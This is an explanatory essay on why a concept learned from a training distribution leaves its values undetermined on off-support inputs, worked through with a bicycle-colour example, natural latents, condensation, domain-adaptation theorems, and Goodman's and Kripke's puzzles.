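# What a learned concept means on inputs outside the training support

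## Learned concepts, training distributions and supports

A learned concept is a rule for sorting or scoring inputs that a person or machine has acquired from examples. Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier to label bicycles as red or blue, using only photographs of bicycles with frames of one colour. The classifier labels new photographs of such bicycles without mistakes. Given a bicycle whose front half is red and whose rear half is blue, it still returns "red" or "blue", because it has no other outputs, but none of the training photographs showed which label would be right. A child who had learned the words from the same photographs would be in much the same position, and so would the child's parents, who might disagree about the label.

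### A distribution over five bicycles

A classifier's input space contains every input it could receive. For colour photographs, this means every possible grid of pixel values, the vast majority of which look like static. A probability distribution over the input space describes how often each input occurs, and the training distribution is the one from which the training examples are drawn. As a small example, suppose that the input space has only five members.

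| Bicycle | Probability | Chance that 100 photographs all miss it | Chance that 10,000 all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red | 0.600 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| All blue | 0.380 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Red frame, blue saddle | 0.019 | 15% | practically 0 |
| Blue frame, red saddle | 0.001 | 90% | 0.005% |
| Front half red, rear half blue | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The engineer chooses a loss, a number that is higher for worse answers, and adjusts the program until the average loss over the training photographs (the training loss) is low. For any fixed rule f, the training loss approaches the expected loss as the photographs multiply:

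L(f) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(f(x), y(x))

The sum runs over all inputs x, where p(x) is the probability of the input, f(x) is the rule's answer, y(x) is the right label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the frame determines the right label. A rule that labels bicycles by the saddle is wrong on both bicycles with odd saddles, so its expected loss is 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.020. A rule that labels them by the frame has an expected loss of 0 whatever it answers for the half-and-half bicycle, because that bicycle has probability 0.

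The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, here the first four bicycles. The half-and-half bicycle is an off-support input. Continuous quantities need a more precise definition, because a value can have probability zero even when it lies among values that occur often. If a shade of red is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the exact shade 0.5 has probability zero, although shades close to it turn up all the time. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the support as the intersection of all closed sets that have probability one, or informally the "smallest set of probability 1". This means that an input belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability, so 0.5 is in the support and 1.5 is not. A null set is any set of inputs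 whose total probability is zero. The inputs off the support form a null set, but so does the single shade 0.5, which is in the support.

An extension of a concept assigns values to off-support inputs and agrees with the concept on the support. "Go by the front half of the frame" and "go by the rear half" are two extensions of the same bicycle concept. The choice of extension matters for any system meant to act on a concept such as "harm", because its examples of harm all come from situations that had already arisen or that someone had thought to write down. In a new kind of situation, such as one involving a way of influencing people that did not exist when its makers collected the examples, the system acts on some extension of the concept. A good record on familiar cases does not show that people would endorse that extension.

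### Unseen, rare and off-support inputs

Nearly every photograph that a classifier is given after training was absent from the training sample. A sample of 100 photographs, for example, has about a one in seven chance of containing no red frame with a blue saddle. That combination would then be unseen but still inside the support, and a larger sample will almost certainly include it.

A rare input also has positive probability, but so little that training is unlikely to have included it. Rarity is relative to the size of the sample, so the blue frame with the red saddle is rare for an engineer with 100 photographs and common for one with 10,000. Rare inputs are also hard to study by testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n random samples give almost no information about events much less likely than 1 in n, because the count is nearly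 always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that training minimises an average, which allows very bad outputs on a small set of inputs, and that improbable events eventually become certain when a model is used on a large scale. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per query has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a billion queries.

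Increasing the sample from 100 photographs to ten billion would not settle whether the learned concept applies to the half-and-half bicycle, because the bicycle lies outside the support of the training distribution. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) accordingly treats prediction beyond the support as ill-posed unless one assumes something about how the new input relates to the old ones.

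Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of training inputs and that of later inputs. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives the usual formulation, in which training data and test data come from different distributions. Such a shift may or may not include inputs outside the training support. If red saddles come into fashion and blue frames with red saddles rise from 0.001 to 0.300 of all bicycles, the expected loss of the saddle rule rises from 0.020 to at least 0.300, even though every bicycle is still in the training support. If a manufacturer starts to sell half-and-half frames, some of the new inputs are outside it.

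An engineer can't check directly which of these has happened, because they have to estimate the support from a sample. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, defines "out-of-support" as regions where the training density is zero, but then judges it by the range that the training points cover. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) counts only what lies within a set distance of some training case as supported. Both are workable approximations, but both can misclassify a rare input that the sample missed.

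### Outside the convex hull

Another common test of novelty is whether an input falls outside the convex hull of the training sample, which is the set of all weighted averages of the sample's points. For two points, the hull is the segment between them; for points scattered on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call it interpolation when a new input falls inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation when it falls outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the same distinction.

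Their argument starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. It concerns N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, and one more point drawn the same way. As d grows, the chance that the extra point lies in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N falls short of it. Because the theorem describes a limit, the threshold is only a rough guide for any fixed d. At d = 100 it is about 11 trillion points, and a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

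Even if photographs fill only a thin part of pixel space, new ones can still fall outside the training hull. Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of training points needed to keep new ones inside the hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds all the data. This was true even for points on a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of one however many dimensions it winds through. When the team cut larger patches from the centres of pictures in three standard collections, the share of test pictures inside the training hull fell exponentially. The share also fell with dimension in a trained network's internal representations. The team picked coordinates at random from the 512 that a pretrained ResNet18 network computes for each picture. With 10 coordinates, 90% of ImageNet test pictures lay inside the hull, with 20 it was 26%, and with 30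 it was 1%.

These were ordinary test pictures, the kind such networks do well on. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that almost all successful prediction in high dimensions is extrapolation by this definition, so the definition is a poor guide to accuracy.

The convex hull of the training sample is an equally poor guide to the support. If points are drawn uniformly from a circle, a new point from the same circle is in the support but, with probability 1, outside the hull of any finite sample. As the sample grows, the centre of the circle soon falls inside the hull, although the distribution never produces it. The same problem arises with the bicycles if each frame is recorded by the redness of its front and rear halves, so that an all-red frame is (1, 1) and an all-blue one is (0, 0). The hull is then the segment between these two points. The half-and-half frame at (1, 0) lies off the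 segment and an evenly purple frame at (0.5, 0.5) lies in the middle of it, but the training distribution gives both probability zero. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, give an example from medical records, where the hull of a male and a female patient contains one who is 50% each. They also warn that an input outside the hull need not come from a different distribution. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) blurs the distinction between hull and support by presenting the hull result as a motive for methods of out-of-support prediction, although ordinary test points can lie outside the hull and well within the support.

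Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. He compressed the 128-unit last hidden layer of small image classifiers to 4 or 8 dimensions, which preserved their accuracy, and found that most test pictures then lay inside the training hull. With 16 dimensions only about half did, so he could compare the two measures, and distance to the nearest training picture predicted a correct answer more reliably than hull membership. The experiments cover only small networks and two simple picture collections, but they suggest that closeness to the training data, in a suitable representation, tracks accuracy better than the hull does, and the two sides nearly agree on this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that both accounts are probably right, since a prediction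 can be extrapolation by the hull and close to interpolation along the thin surface where the data lie.

### Whether any photograph has probability zero

Photographs don't have probabilities as tidy as those of the five bicycles. A camera sensor adds a little random noise to every pixel, and if that noise follows a bell curve, which never quite reaches zero, then any scene could in principle yield any grid of pixel values. The support is then the whole input space, so no input lies outside it. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) argues on these grounds that natural data lie close to a low-dimensional surface but almost never exactly on one, and that no output is impossible. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise was almost invisible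 to the eye, but it expanded the support from a thin surface to the whole input space.

Taken literally, the support is a fragile notion, but it remains useful because the probabilities involved are so small. For noise of that size to turn half of a red frame blue, thousands of pixel values would each have to change by about 0.5, or fifty standard deviations. The chance of that for a single value is below one in 10⁵⁰⁰, so no training set will ever contain such an image. Even if one did, the label would describe the bicycle in front of the camera, which was red, so sensor noise fills the gap in the distribution without showing what the concept should cover.

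Researchers who model images mostly keep the idealisation knowing that it is inexact. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues grant that exact support on a low-dimensional surface may be "slightly off", but defend it as a first step that explains how image generators behave in practice. *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2026) still adopts it. For a learned concept, probability zero represents the limit as an input's weight in the loss becomes very small. Using it separates what the data leave undetermined from how much data there is.

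### Whether anything is off-support for a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens so far. It gives every token some probability, and hence every string, although the distribution of the training text may give some strings none. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one. The uniform part protects against very large losses, because the loss on an observed word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the true distribution has a weight of 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a word that could never occur in its context still has a probability of about four in a million. A positive probability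 from the model is therefore no evidence that the training distribution could have produced the string.

It is hard to name a string that has a probability of exactly zero in the distribution of text people write, since anyone can type anything. Most long sentences are new, but they are inside the support, and models handle them well. Strings of random characters are better described as extremely rare than as outside the support.

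The clearest candidates for inputs strictly outside the training support are unusual token sequences that spell ordinary text. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts a given text in one fixed way. The word "cat" may always be a single token, although the vocabulary would also allow "c" followed by "at". The number of alternative cuts grows exponentially with the length of the text, and a model trained on the fixed cuts sees almost none of them. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave randomly cut texts to three models that had received further training on requests and replies. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. Models without that further training produced garbled text. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that both kinds of model treat the unusual cuts as misspellings,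 which do occur in the training text, and that the models without further training go on to imitate them.

That robustness varies across models and languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. They measured average losses of about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, with larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

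## Why a definition tied to a distribution is silent outside its support

The rule that labels bicycles by the frame has an expected loss of 0 whatever it answers for the half-and-half bicycle. The same gap appears in any definition that picks out a concept by means of a probability distribution alone, and that includes two recent mathematical theories of what concepts are. The argument has three premises:

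1. The concept is whatever rule satisfies a condition C, and C refers only to a distribution P.
2. If a rule satisfies C, so does every rule that differs from it only on a null set of P.
3. The input x* belongs to a null set of P.

C therefore does not fix the concept's value at x*. If a rule satisfies C, we can change its answer at x* to anything. The change affects only a null set, so the new rule also satisfies C and is an equally good candidate for the concept.

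The third premise holds for every input outside the support, but it also holds for many inputs inside it. For example, each exact shade of red in a continuous range has probability zero, including the shades in the training photographs. The argument by itself would therefore leave the concept undetermined at every one of them. Requiring scores to be continuous solves this problem inside the support. Suppose two rules give continuous scores that agree except on a null set. If the scores differed at some input in the support, they would also differ throughout a small neighbourhood of it, which has positive probability, contradicting the assumption. Continuity isn't enough outside the support, because two continuous scores can agree everywhere on the support and still differ beyond it. Only stronger assumptions, such as ones about smoothness or symmetry, narrow the choice there.

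The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is the natural one to reject. One could define the concept as the simplest rule that satisfies C, or as the rule that a particular learner arrives at, but then something other than the distribution settles the new case. (Philosophers know a similar puzzle about words, in which a rule named "quus" matches addition on every sum that anyone has worked out but differs on others.) The second premise fails for some conditions. Whether a rule "has the lowest worst-case loss over all possible inputs" can depend on its output for a single input, however improbable. But to apply that condition, the engineer would need the right label for the half-and-half bicycle, which the photographs did not supply.

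### Expected loss and conditional expectation

For the minimiser of expected loss, the second premise takes one line to prove. Let f and g be two rules that differ only on a null set N. Then

L(f) − L(g) = Σ p(x) · [ℓ(f(x), y(x)) − ℓ(g(x), y(x))] = 0

where the sum runs over the inputs in N, all of which have p(x) = 0. For continuous inputs an integral over N replaces the sum, and it is zero as well. If f has the lowest possible expected loss, then so does g.

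A conditional expectation is the average of one quantity given the value of another, such as the average price of a bicycle given its colour. Many trained systems approximate one. A network that minimises expected squared error on prices approaches the average price given the photograph, and a language model that minimises the logarithmic loss approaches the probability of each next token given the text so far. When the inputs are discrete, the formula is

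E[Y | X = x] = Σ y · P(X = x, Y = y) / P(X = x)

where the sum runs over the possible values y. For the half-and-half bicycle this is 0/0. The general definition, which Andrey Kolmogorov introduced in 1933, avoids the division. It counts a function g as a conditional expectation if, for every set A of inputs, g(X) and Y have the same total over A when P supplies the weights. A null set adds nothing to either total, so g can take any values there. Any two functions that meet the definition agree except on a null set, and probabilists call each of them a "version" of the conditional expectation.

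Taking a limit doesn't determine the missing value, because the result depends on the average price we assign when we modify the distribution. Suppose we give the half-and-half bicycle a small probability ε, calculate the conditional expectation of its price, and let ε shrink to zero. If such bicycles sell for £300 on average in the modified distribution, the conditional expectation is £300 for every positive ε, so the limit is £300. If we had chosen an average of £500, the limit would be £500.

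### Natural latents

A more ambitious kind of definition is meant to identify the concepts that different minds would share. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can guarantee that its concepts translate into another's. They start from W. V. O. Quine's well-known problem that two models can make the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. Yet babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing the words.

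In the formal set-up, two agents called Alice and Bob each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains observable variables, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ, which is a hidden quantity that the agent uses to explain the observables. Three conditions matter:

- Agreement on observables: both models assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
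- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any chunk of the gas measures the temperature of the whole. Once that temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk carry no further information about those in a distant chunk. Not every distribution has a natural latent. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias have none, even approximately, because a single flip reveals too little about the bias.

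The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. To prove the exact case, let Λ satisfy mediation and let Λ′ satisfy redundancy, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For a fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

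Translation follows from this. Suppose the two agents agree on observables and Bob's latent satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's latent satisfies mediation and is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use, then it is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

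The theorem allows for small errors, measured as entropy, the average number of bits still needed to learn a quantity. In one worked example, a person flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same majority. Given the second batch, the first majority has an entropy of only 0.058 bits, so the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

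### Two patches of one bicycle

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with small patches from a picture of a bicycle, any one of which reveals the bicycle's colour. Suppose 60% of bicycles are red and 40% are blue, each a single colour. Let X₁ record the colour of a patch at the front of the frame and whether that patch is scratched, and let X₂ record the same for a patch at the rear. Scratches occur independently. Colour is then a natural latent because either patch reveals it, and the front patch carries no further information about the rear one once the colour is known (mediation). If Bob's latent is which of five tins of paint the factory used, three of them red and two blue, it also satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent (colour) is a function of Bob's, as the theorem requires.

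Here f₁ reads the colour of the front patch and f₂ reads the colour of the rear patch. The paper states that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) holds "with probability 1". On a bicycle with a red front patch and a blue rear patch, f₁ gives red and f₂ gives blue. This combination has probability zero, so it doesn't violate the condition, but it leaves Λ without a definite value. Alice can take the front patch's colour as the latent, and Bob can take the rear patch's. A third agent can use a latent that equals the shared colour when the patches match and "two-coloured" when they don't. All three latents satisfy mediation and redundancy under the original distribution, and each is a function of the others with probability 1. The three agents would translate "red" as "red" without error until they saw a bicycle whose patches didn't match.

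Defining the latent by a conditional probability leads to the same place. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier post in which Wentworth and Lorell set out the theory, defines a latent by its probability distribution given the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the colour is red, given a red front patch and a blue rear patch, is

(0.6 × 1 × 0) / (0.6 × 1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 × 1) = 0/0

The gap follows from what makes the latent natural. If a latent takes the values red and blue, each with positive probability, then a red front patch sometimes occurs and so does a blue rear patch, but redundancy requires that the two never occur together. With ten colours, redundancy excludes 90 of the 100 pairs. *The Math* describes zero probabilities as "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case. If every combination of parts has positive probability, an exact natural latent exists only when the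 parts are independent, and then it carries no information. So whenever an exact natural latent is informative, some combinations of familiar parts lie outside the support, and its two readings conflict on those combinations.

The conflict remains even when the theorem allows for errors. Suppose one bicycle in a thousand has patches of different colours. Alice again uses the colour of the front patch, and Bob uses the colour of the rear patch. Both latents still satisfy mediation exactly. Given either latent, the other has at most 0.011 bits of entropy, compared with about 0.97 bits for the colour itself. This is an excellent match by the theorem's standard, although Alice and Bob disagree about every two-coloured bicycle.

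### What happens to a natural latent when the distribution changes

The translation theorem assumes that both agents have the same distribution over the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that the guarantee can fail badly when the two distributions are merely close. Its counterexample is a communication channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and the output equals the input, so its natural latent is the whole message. The other is almost certain that the hardware is broken and the output is unrelated to the input, so its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The two latents then meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but they differ in content by a million bits.

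The two distributions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that data from one distribution provide against the other. An agent who believed that the channel was broken and then saw the first fifty output bits match the input would consider a working channel about as likely as a broken one, and a few more matches would make the agent nearly certain that it worked. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that natural latents are not necessarily robust even to relatively small updates. In the discussion under the forum version of the 2025 paper, one of them repeats this caveat and adds that an alternative formulation in terms of algorithmic information partly avoids the problem.

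The post also offers a partial repair, which is to construct a latent by resampling each part of the data from its distribution given the other parts. In the channel example, the agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what each value of the latent implies about the channel's input and output differs by only about 100 bits on average. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, but calls it "mediocre" because it grows with the number of variables.

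Bounds based on this divergence do not cover the half-and-half bicycle. If a new distribution gives that bicycle positive probability and the old one gives it none, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is infinite. The divergence of the old distribution from the new may be small, but it is an average under the old distribution, which gives the bicycle no weight.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, comes closer to the problem of new cases. It starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. According to its theorem, if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions whatever the mixture's weights, then it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. This gives a reason to speak of one colour concept across markers and cars if the mixture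 included both, but the theorem gives no guarantee for distributions outside the mixture.

### Condensation

In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), Sam Eisenstat also aims to show that agents who organise the same information well will arrive at corresponding concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from notebooks, and each notebook has tags that list the questions it helps with. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to keep the total length of the fetched notebooks short, so it helps to put information that several questions share into a notebook of its own.

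Suppose that red and blue bicycles are equally common, that the front and rear patches are each scratched half the time, and that a clerk answers questions about one patch or both. If the clerk keeps a notebook for each patch, recording its colour and whether it is scratched, each notebook holds 2 bits. Answering a question about both patches then takes 4 bits, because the clerk reads the colour twice. With one notebook for the colour and one for each scratch, at 1 bit apiece, the same answer takes 3 bits, and an answer about one patch still takes 2. These are the lowest possible numbers, since they equal the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat calls a system of latents that reaches this limit for every set of questions a perfect condensation. By the agreement theorem, two approximately perfect condensations of the same variables must approximately correspond, in the sense that concepts in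 one can be worked out from concepts in the other.

Entropy is an average under a distribution, so the null-set argument applies again. An outcome of probability zero adds nothing to the average, so the colour notebook can contain anything for the half-and-half bicycle. Another version of the theory replaces entropies with the lengths of particular strings, so it has no distribution and no null sets. But its list of questions is still fixed in advance, and Demski notes that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to a question outside the list.

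Both theories derive shared concepts from variables that the agents already share, as Demski points out in *Condensation and relevance* (2026). The open problems listed under objectivity in Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) also assume shared variables. They concern weaker conditions for agreement and more realistic examples, such as random walks and models of magnets near a critical temperature, but in each case the theorem compares two accounts of the same random variables. Even with shared variables, agreement is not guaranteed, since some distributions have no near-perfect condensation. The theorems are evidence that minds with similar experience will share concepts for that experience, but they don't show that those minds would extend the concepts beyond it in the same way.

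### Inputs that are merely very improbable

The null-set argument requires probabilities of exactly zero, and a critic can object that no real input is impossible. Sensor noise alone could in principle produce any photograph. If the half-and-half bicycle has any positive probability, the rule with the lowest expected loss has to label it correctly.

This is right for exact minimisers, but the condition on the concept becomes extremely weak for improbable inputs. If the loss on any input lies between 0 and B, changing the answer on an input of probability p changes the expected loss by at most pB. With p = 10⁻¹² and B = 1, the right and wrong answers differ in expected loss by at most a trillionth.

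Training would almost never detect it. The chance that a billion independent samples include the input at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about once in a thousand training runs. In the other 999 runs, two rules that differ only on this input have exactly the same training loss.

In practice, engineers also accept rules whose expected loss is slightly above the minimum. If they accept any expected loss within τ of the minimum, they leave open the answers on any set of inputs whose total probability is at most τ/B. With a tolerance of 0.001, a rule can mislabel every blue frame with a red saddle, which made up 0.001 of all bicycles in the original example. So any real training process leaves answers open on some sets of small positive probability, as well as on the null sets covered by the strict argument.

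The bound requires a limit on the loss. Logarithmic loss has no limit in general, but it does when a language model gives every word at least some small fixed probability. If that probability is at least four in a million, the loss on a single word is never more than about 12.4, using natural logarithms, and a case of probability 10⁻¹² contributes at most about 10⁻¹¹ to the expected loss. An engineer can also increase the contribution of rare, dangerous cases by giving them a large weight in the loss, if someone has thought of the cases and can label them.

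A distribution that gives the half-and-half bicycle positive probability, however tiny, must also include a label for it. Suppose one critic proposes a distribution in which such bicycles have probability 10⁻¹² and are labeled red, and another proposes the same distribution but labels them blue. The two proposals define different concepts, and a sample of a billion photographs would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including such a bicycle and revealing which label was right. The label still has to come from whoever supplies it, and making it part of the distribution doesn't make it any easier to find.

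The bound also covers only the average loss under the training distribution. If half-and-half bicycles later reach 30% of the market, the same wrong answer can add as much as 0.3B to the expected loss.

### Wolpert's theorem and the limits of domain adaptation

David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) examines the error a learner makes on inputs absent from its training sample. If every possible labelling of a finite set of inputs has equal weight, all learners have the same expected error on the absent inputs, for losses such as the count of wrong answers.

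Suppose the engineer's sample contains only the all-red and the all-blue bicycle. The other three bicycles can be labeled red or blue in eight different ways. Any answer a learner gives for one of them is wrong in four of the eight, so the learner makes 1.5 mistakes on average across the three. Sorting by the frame, by the saddle, or by the toss of a coin gives the same average. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the learner with the best record on held-back data, also gives this average, and so does choosing the learner with the worst record.

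The equal weighting is a strong assumption, and critics of the theorem's practical relevance usually object to it. A thousand inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and nearly all of them look like a series of coin tosses, in which the labels of seen inputs carry no information about the rest. The labels people care about are far more regular. The theorem allows some learners to do much better than others in the actual world, but it implies that their advantage comes from a fit between their inductive bias and the world, since the training sample alone can't supply it.

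Wolpert's theorem also differs from the null-set argument in that it covers unseen inputs that a larger sample could include. The null-set argument shows that the label of the half-and-half bicycle stays undetermined however large the sample grows, and it does so without averaging over hypothetical labellings.

The second family concerns domain adaptation, in which a learner trains on labelled examples from one distribution, the source, and has to perform well on another, the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál, 2010) considers learners that also receive unlabelled examples from the target, as if the engineer could see photographs of half-and-half bicycles but not their labels. The paper examines three assumptions that might make success possible. The first is that the source and target are similar, meaning that any two rules available to the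 learner disagree about equally often under each. The second is that some available rule has a low error on both distributions. The third, covariate shift, is that each input has the same right label in both, so only the frequencies of the inputs change.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift and a good common rule are not enough to guarantee low error on the target. In the bicycle example, this happens when the source contains only all-red and all-blue frames, the target contains only frames with a red front half and a blue rear half, and the learner must choose between "go by the front" and "go by the rear". The right label for the target could be either red or blue. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no input occurs in both distributions and so no label can change. A good common rule also exists in both cases, since going by the front is perfect if the right label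 is red and going by the rear is perfect if it is blue. But the learner receives the same data in both cases. If it answers red with probability q, its expected error on the target is 1 − q when the right label is red and q when it is blue, so in at least one case the error is 1/2 or more.

Similarity and covariate shift together are not enough either. Suppose the only available rules are "always red" and "always blue". They disagree on every bicycle in both the source and the target, so the two distributions are identical by the similarity measure. If the source contains only all-red frames, the learner still cannot tell whether the half-and-half frames in the target count as red or blue. This example lacks a guarantee that one of the two rules fits both distributions.

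These results undermine a common remedy for distribution shift, which is to weight each training example by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. A half-and-half bicycle has zero probability under the source, so the divisor is zero and there is no training example to reweight. Ben-David and colleagues describe less extreme cases, in which a learner cannot distinguish two tasks using its data, and reweighting greatly improves the result on one but greatly worsens it on the other. Their theorems apply only to learners without labels from the target, and a single labelled photograph of a half-and-half bicycle would be enough to distinguish the two worlds.

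## Whether past use settles new cases

A labelled photograph of a half-red, half-blue bicycle is useful only if the labeller knows whether the bicycle counts as red. The labeller also learned the word "red" from examples, and perhaps none of them was half blue. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone's past use of a word determines how it applies to a new kind of case. The two best-known versions of the problem come from Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke. Each devised an artificial rival to a familiar concept, Goodman to raise a question about prediction and Kripke to raise one about meaning.

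### Goodman's "grue"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman defined the word "grue" relative to a time t. It applies to green things examined before t and to blue things not examined before t. Suppose that t is midnight tonight and that every emerald examined so far was green. Then every one of them was also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations conflict about emeralds that nobody examines until tomorrow, which are green according to the first and blue according to the second. Neither generalisation requires an emerald to change colour, because a green emerald examined today is grue even if it stays green for ever.

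Goodman argued that "grue" is not suspect merely because its definition mentions a time, since the definition of "green" also mentions one if we start from different words. He introduced "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as applying to things examined before t if they are grue and to other things if they are bleen.

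Goodman proposed that people should project the words with the better record of use in past predictions. He called this record entrenchment. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", which people have almost never used to make predictions. Entrenchment helps little with the half-and-half bicycle, because nobody has made many predictions with either "red by the front half" or "red by the rear half".

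Whether tomorrow's emeralds fall outside the training support depends on how we describe the inputs. If an input is only a colour and a shape, tomorrow's emeralds may be just like today's. If it also includes the date of examination, every input from tomorrow falls outside the support. An image classifier that receives no date can't learn "grue", but one that receives a timestamp with each photograph can.

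### Kripke's "quus"

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument that Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person has always used "+" for a different function, called quus:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

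x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every answer the person has ever given fits quus as well as it fits addition. If the person meant quus, the answer to "68 + 57" that agrees with past usage is 5. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, distinguishes two kinds of correctness. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but asks what makes 125 the right answer given what the person meant by "+".

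The sceptic also allows the person a perfect memory and complete knowledge of their past behaviour and thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* therefore classes the problem as metaphysical. If no fact makes it true that the person meant addition, there is nothing definite to remember. To answer the sceptic, a fact would have to make it true that the person meant addition and not quus, and explain why the person ought to answer 125.

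Kripke's sceptic argues that past use fails to settle new cases even if children learn a procedure for addition and not a list of sums. To add two numbers, children count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But people have counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic suggests that "count" may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction in the same way. Kripke also rejects an appeal to the simplicity of addition, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if we already know what would make either of them true.

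### How the two puzzles differ

*On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"* (Ian Hacking, 1993) discusses a passage in which Kripke uses Goodman's word to explain the difference. Goodman asks why, if all the grass seen so far was grue, we shouldn't expect later grass to be grue as well. Kripke asks how anyone can rule out that they used to mean grue by "green", in which case they should now call the sky green and not the grass. We can check the prediction about later grass by looking at it after t. Looking doesn't help with Kripke's question, because everyone agrees about the colour of the grass and the dispute is over which word fits it.

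Both questions arise for the bicycle. Predicting what a child's parents will call it is a problem of Goodman's kind, and an engineer can solve it by showing them the bicycle. Whether their earlier use of "red" required that answer is a problem of Kripke's kind, and collecting more such answers would not help the engineer solve it.

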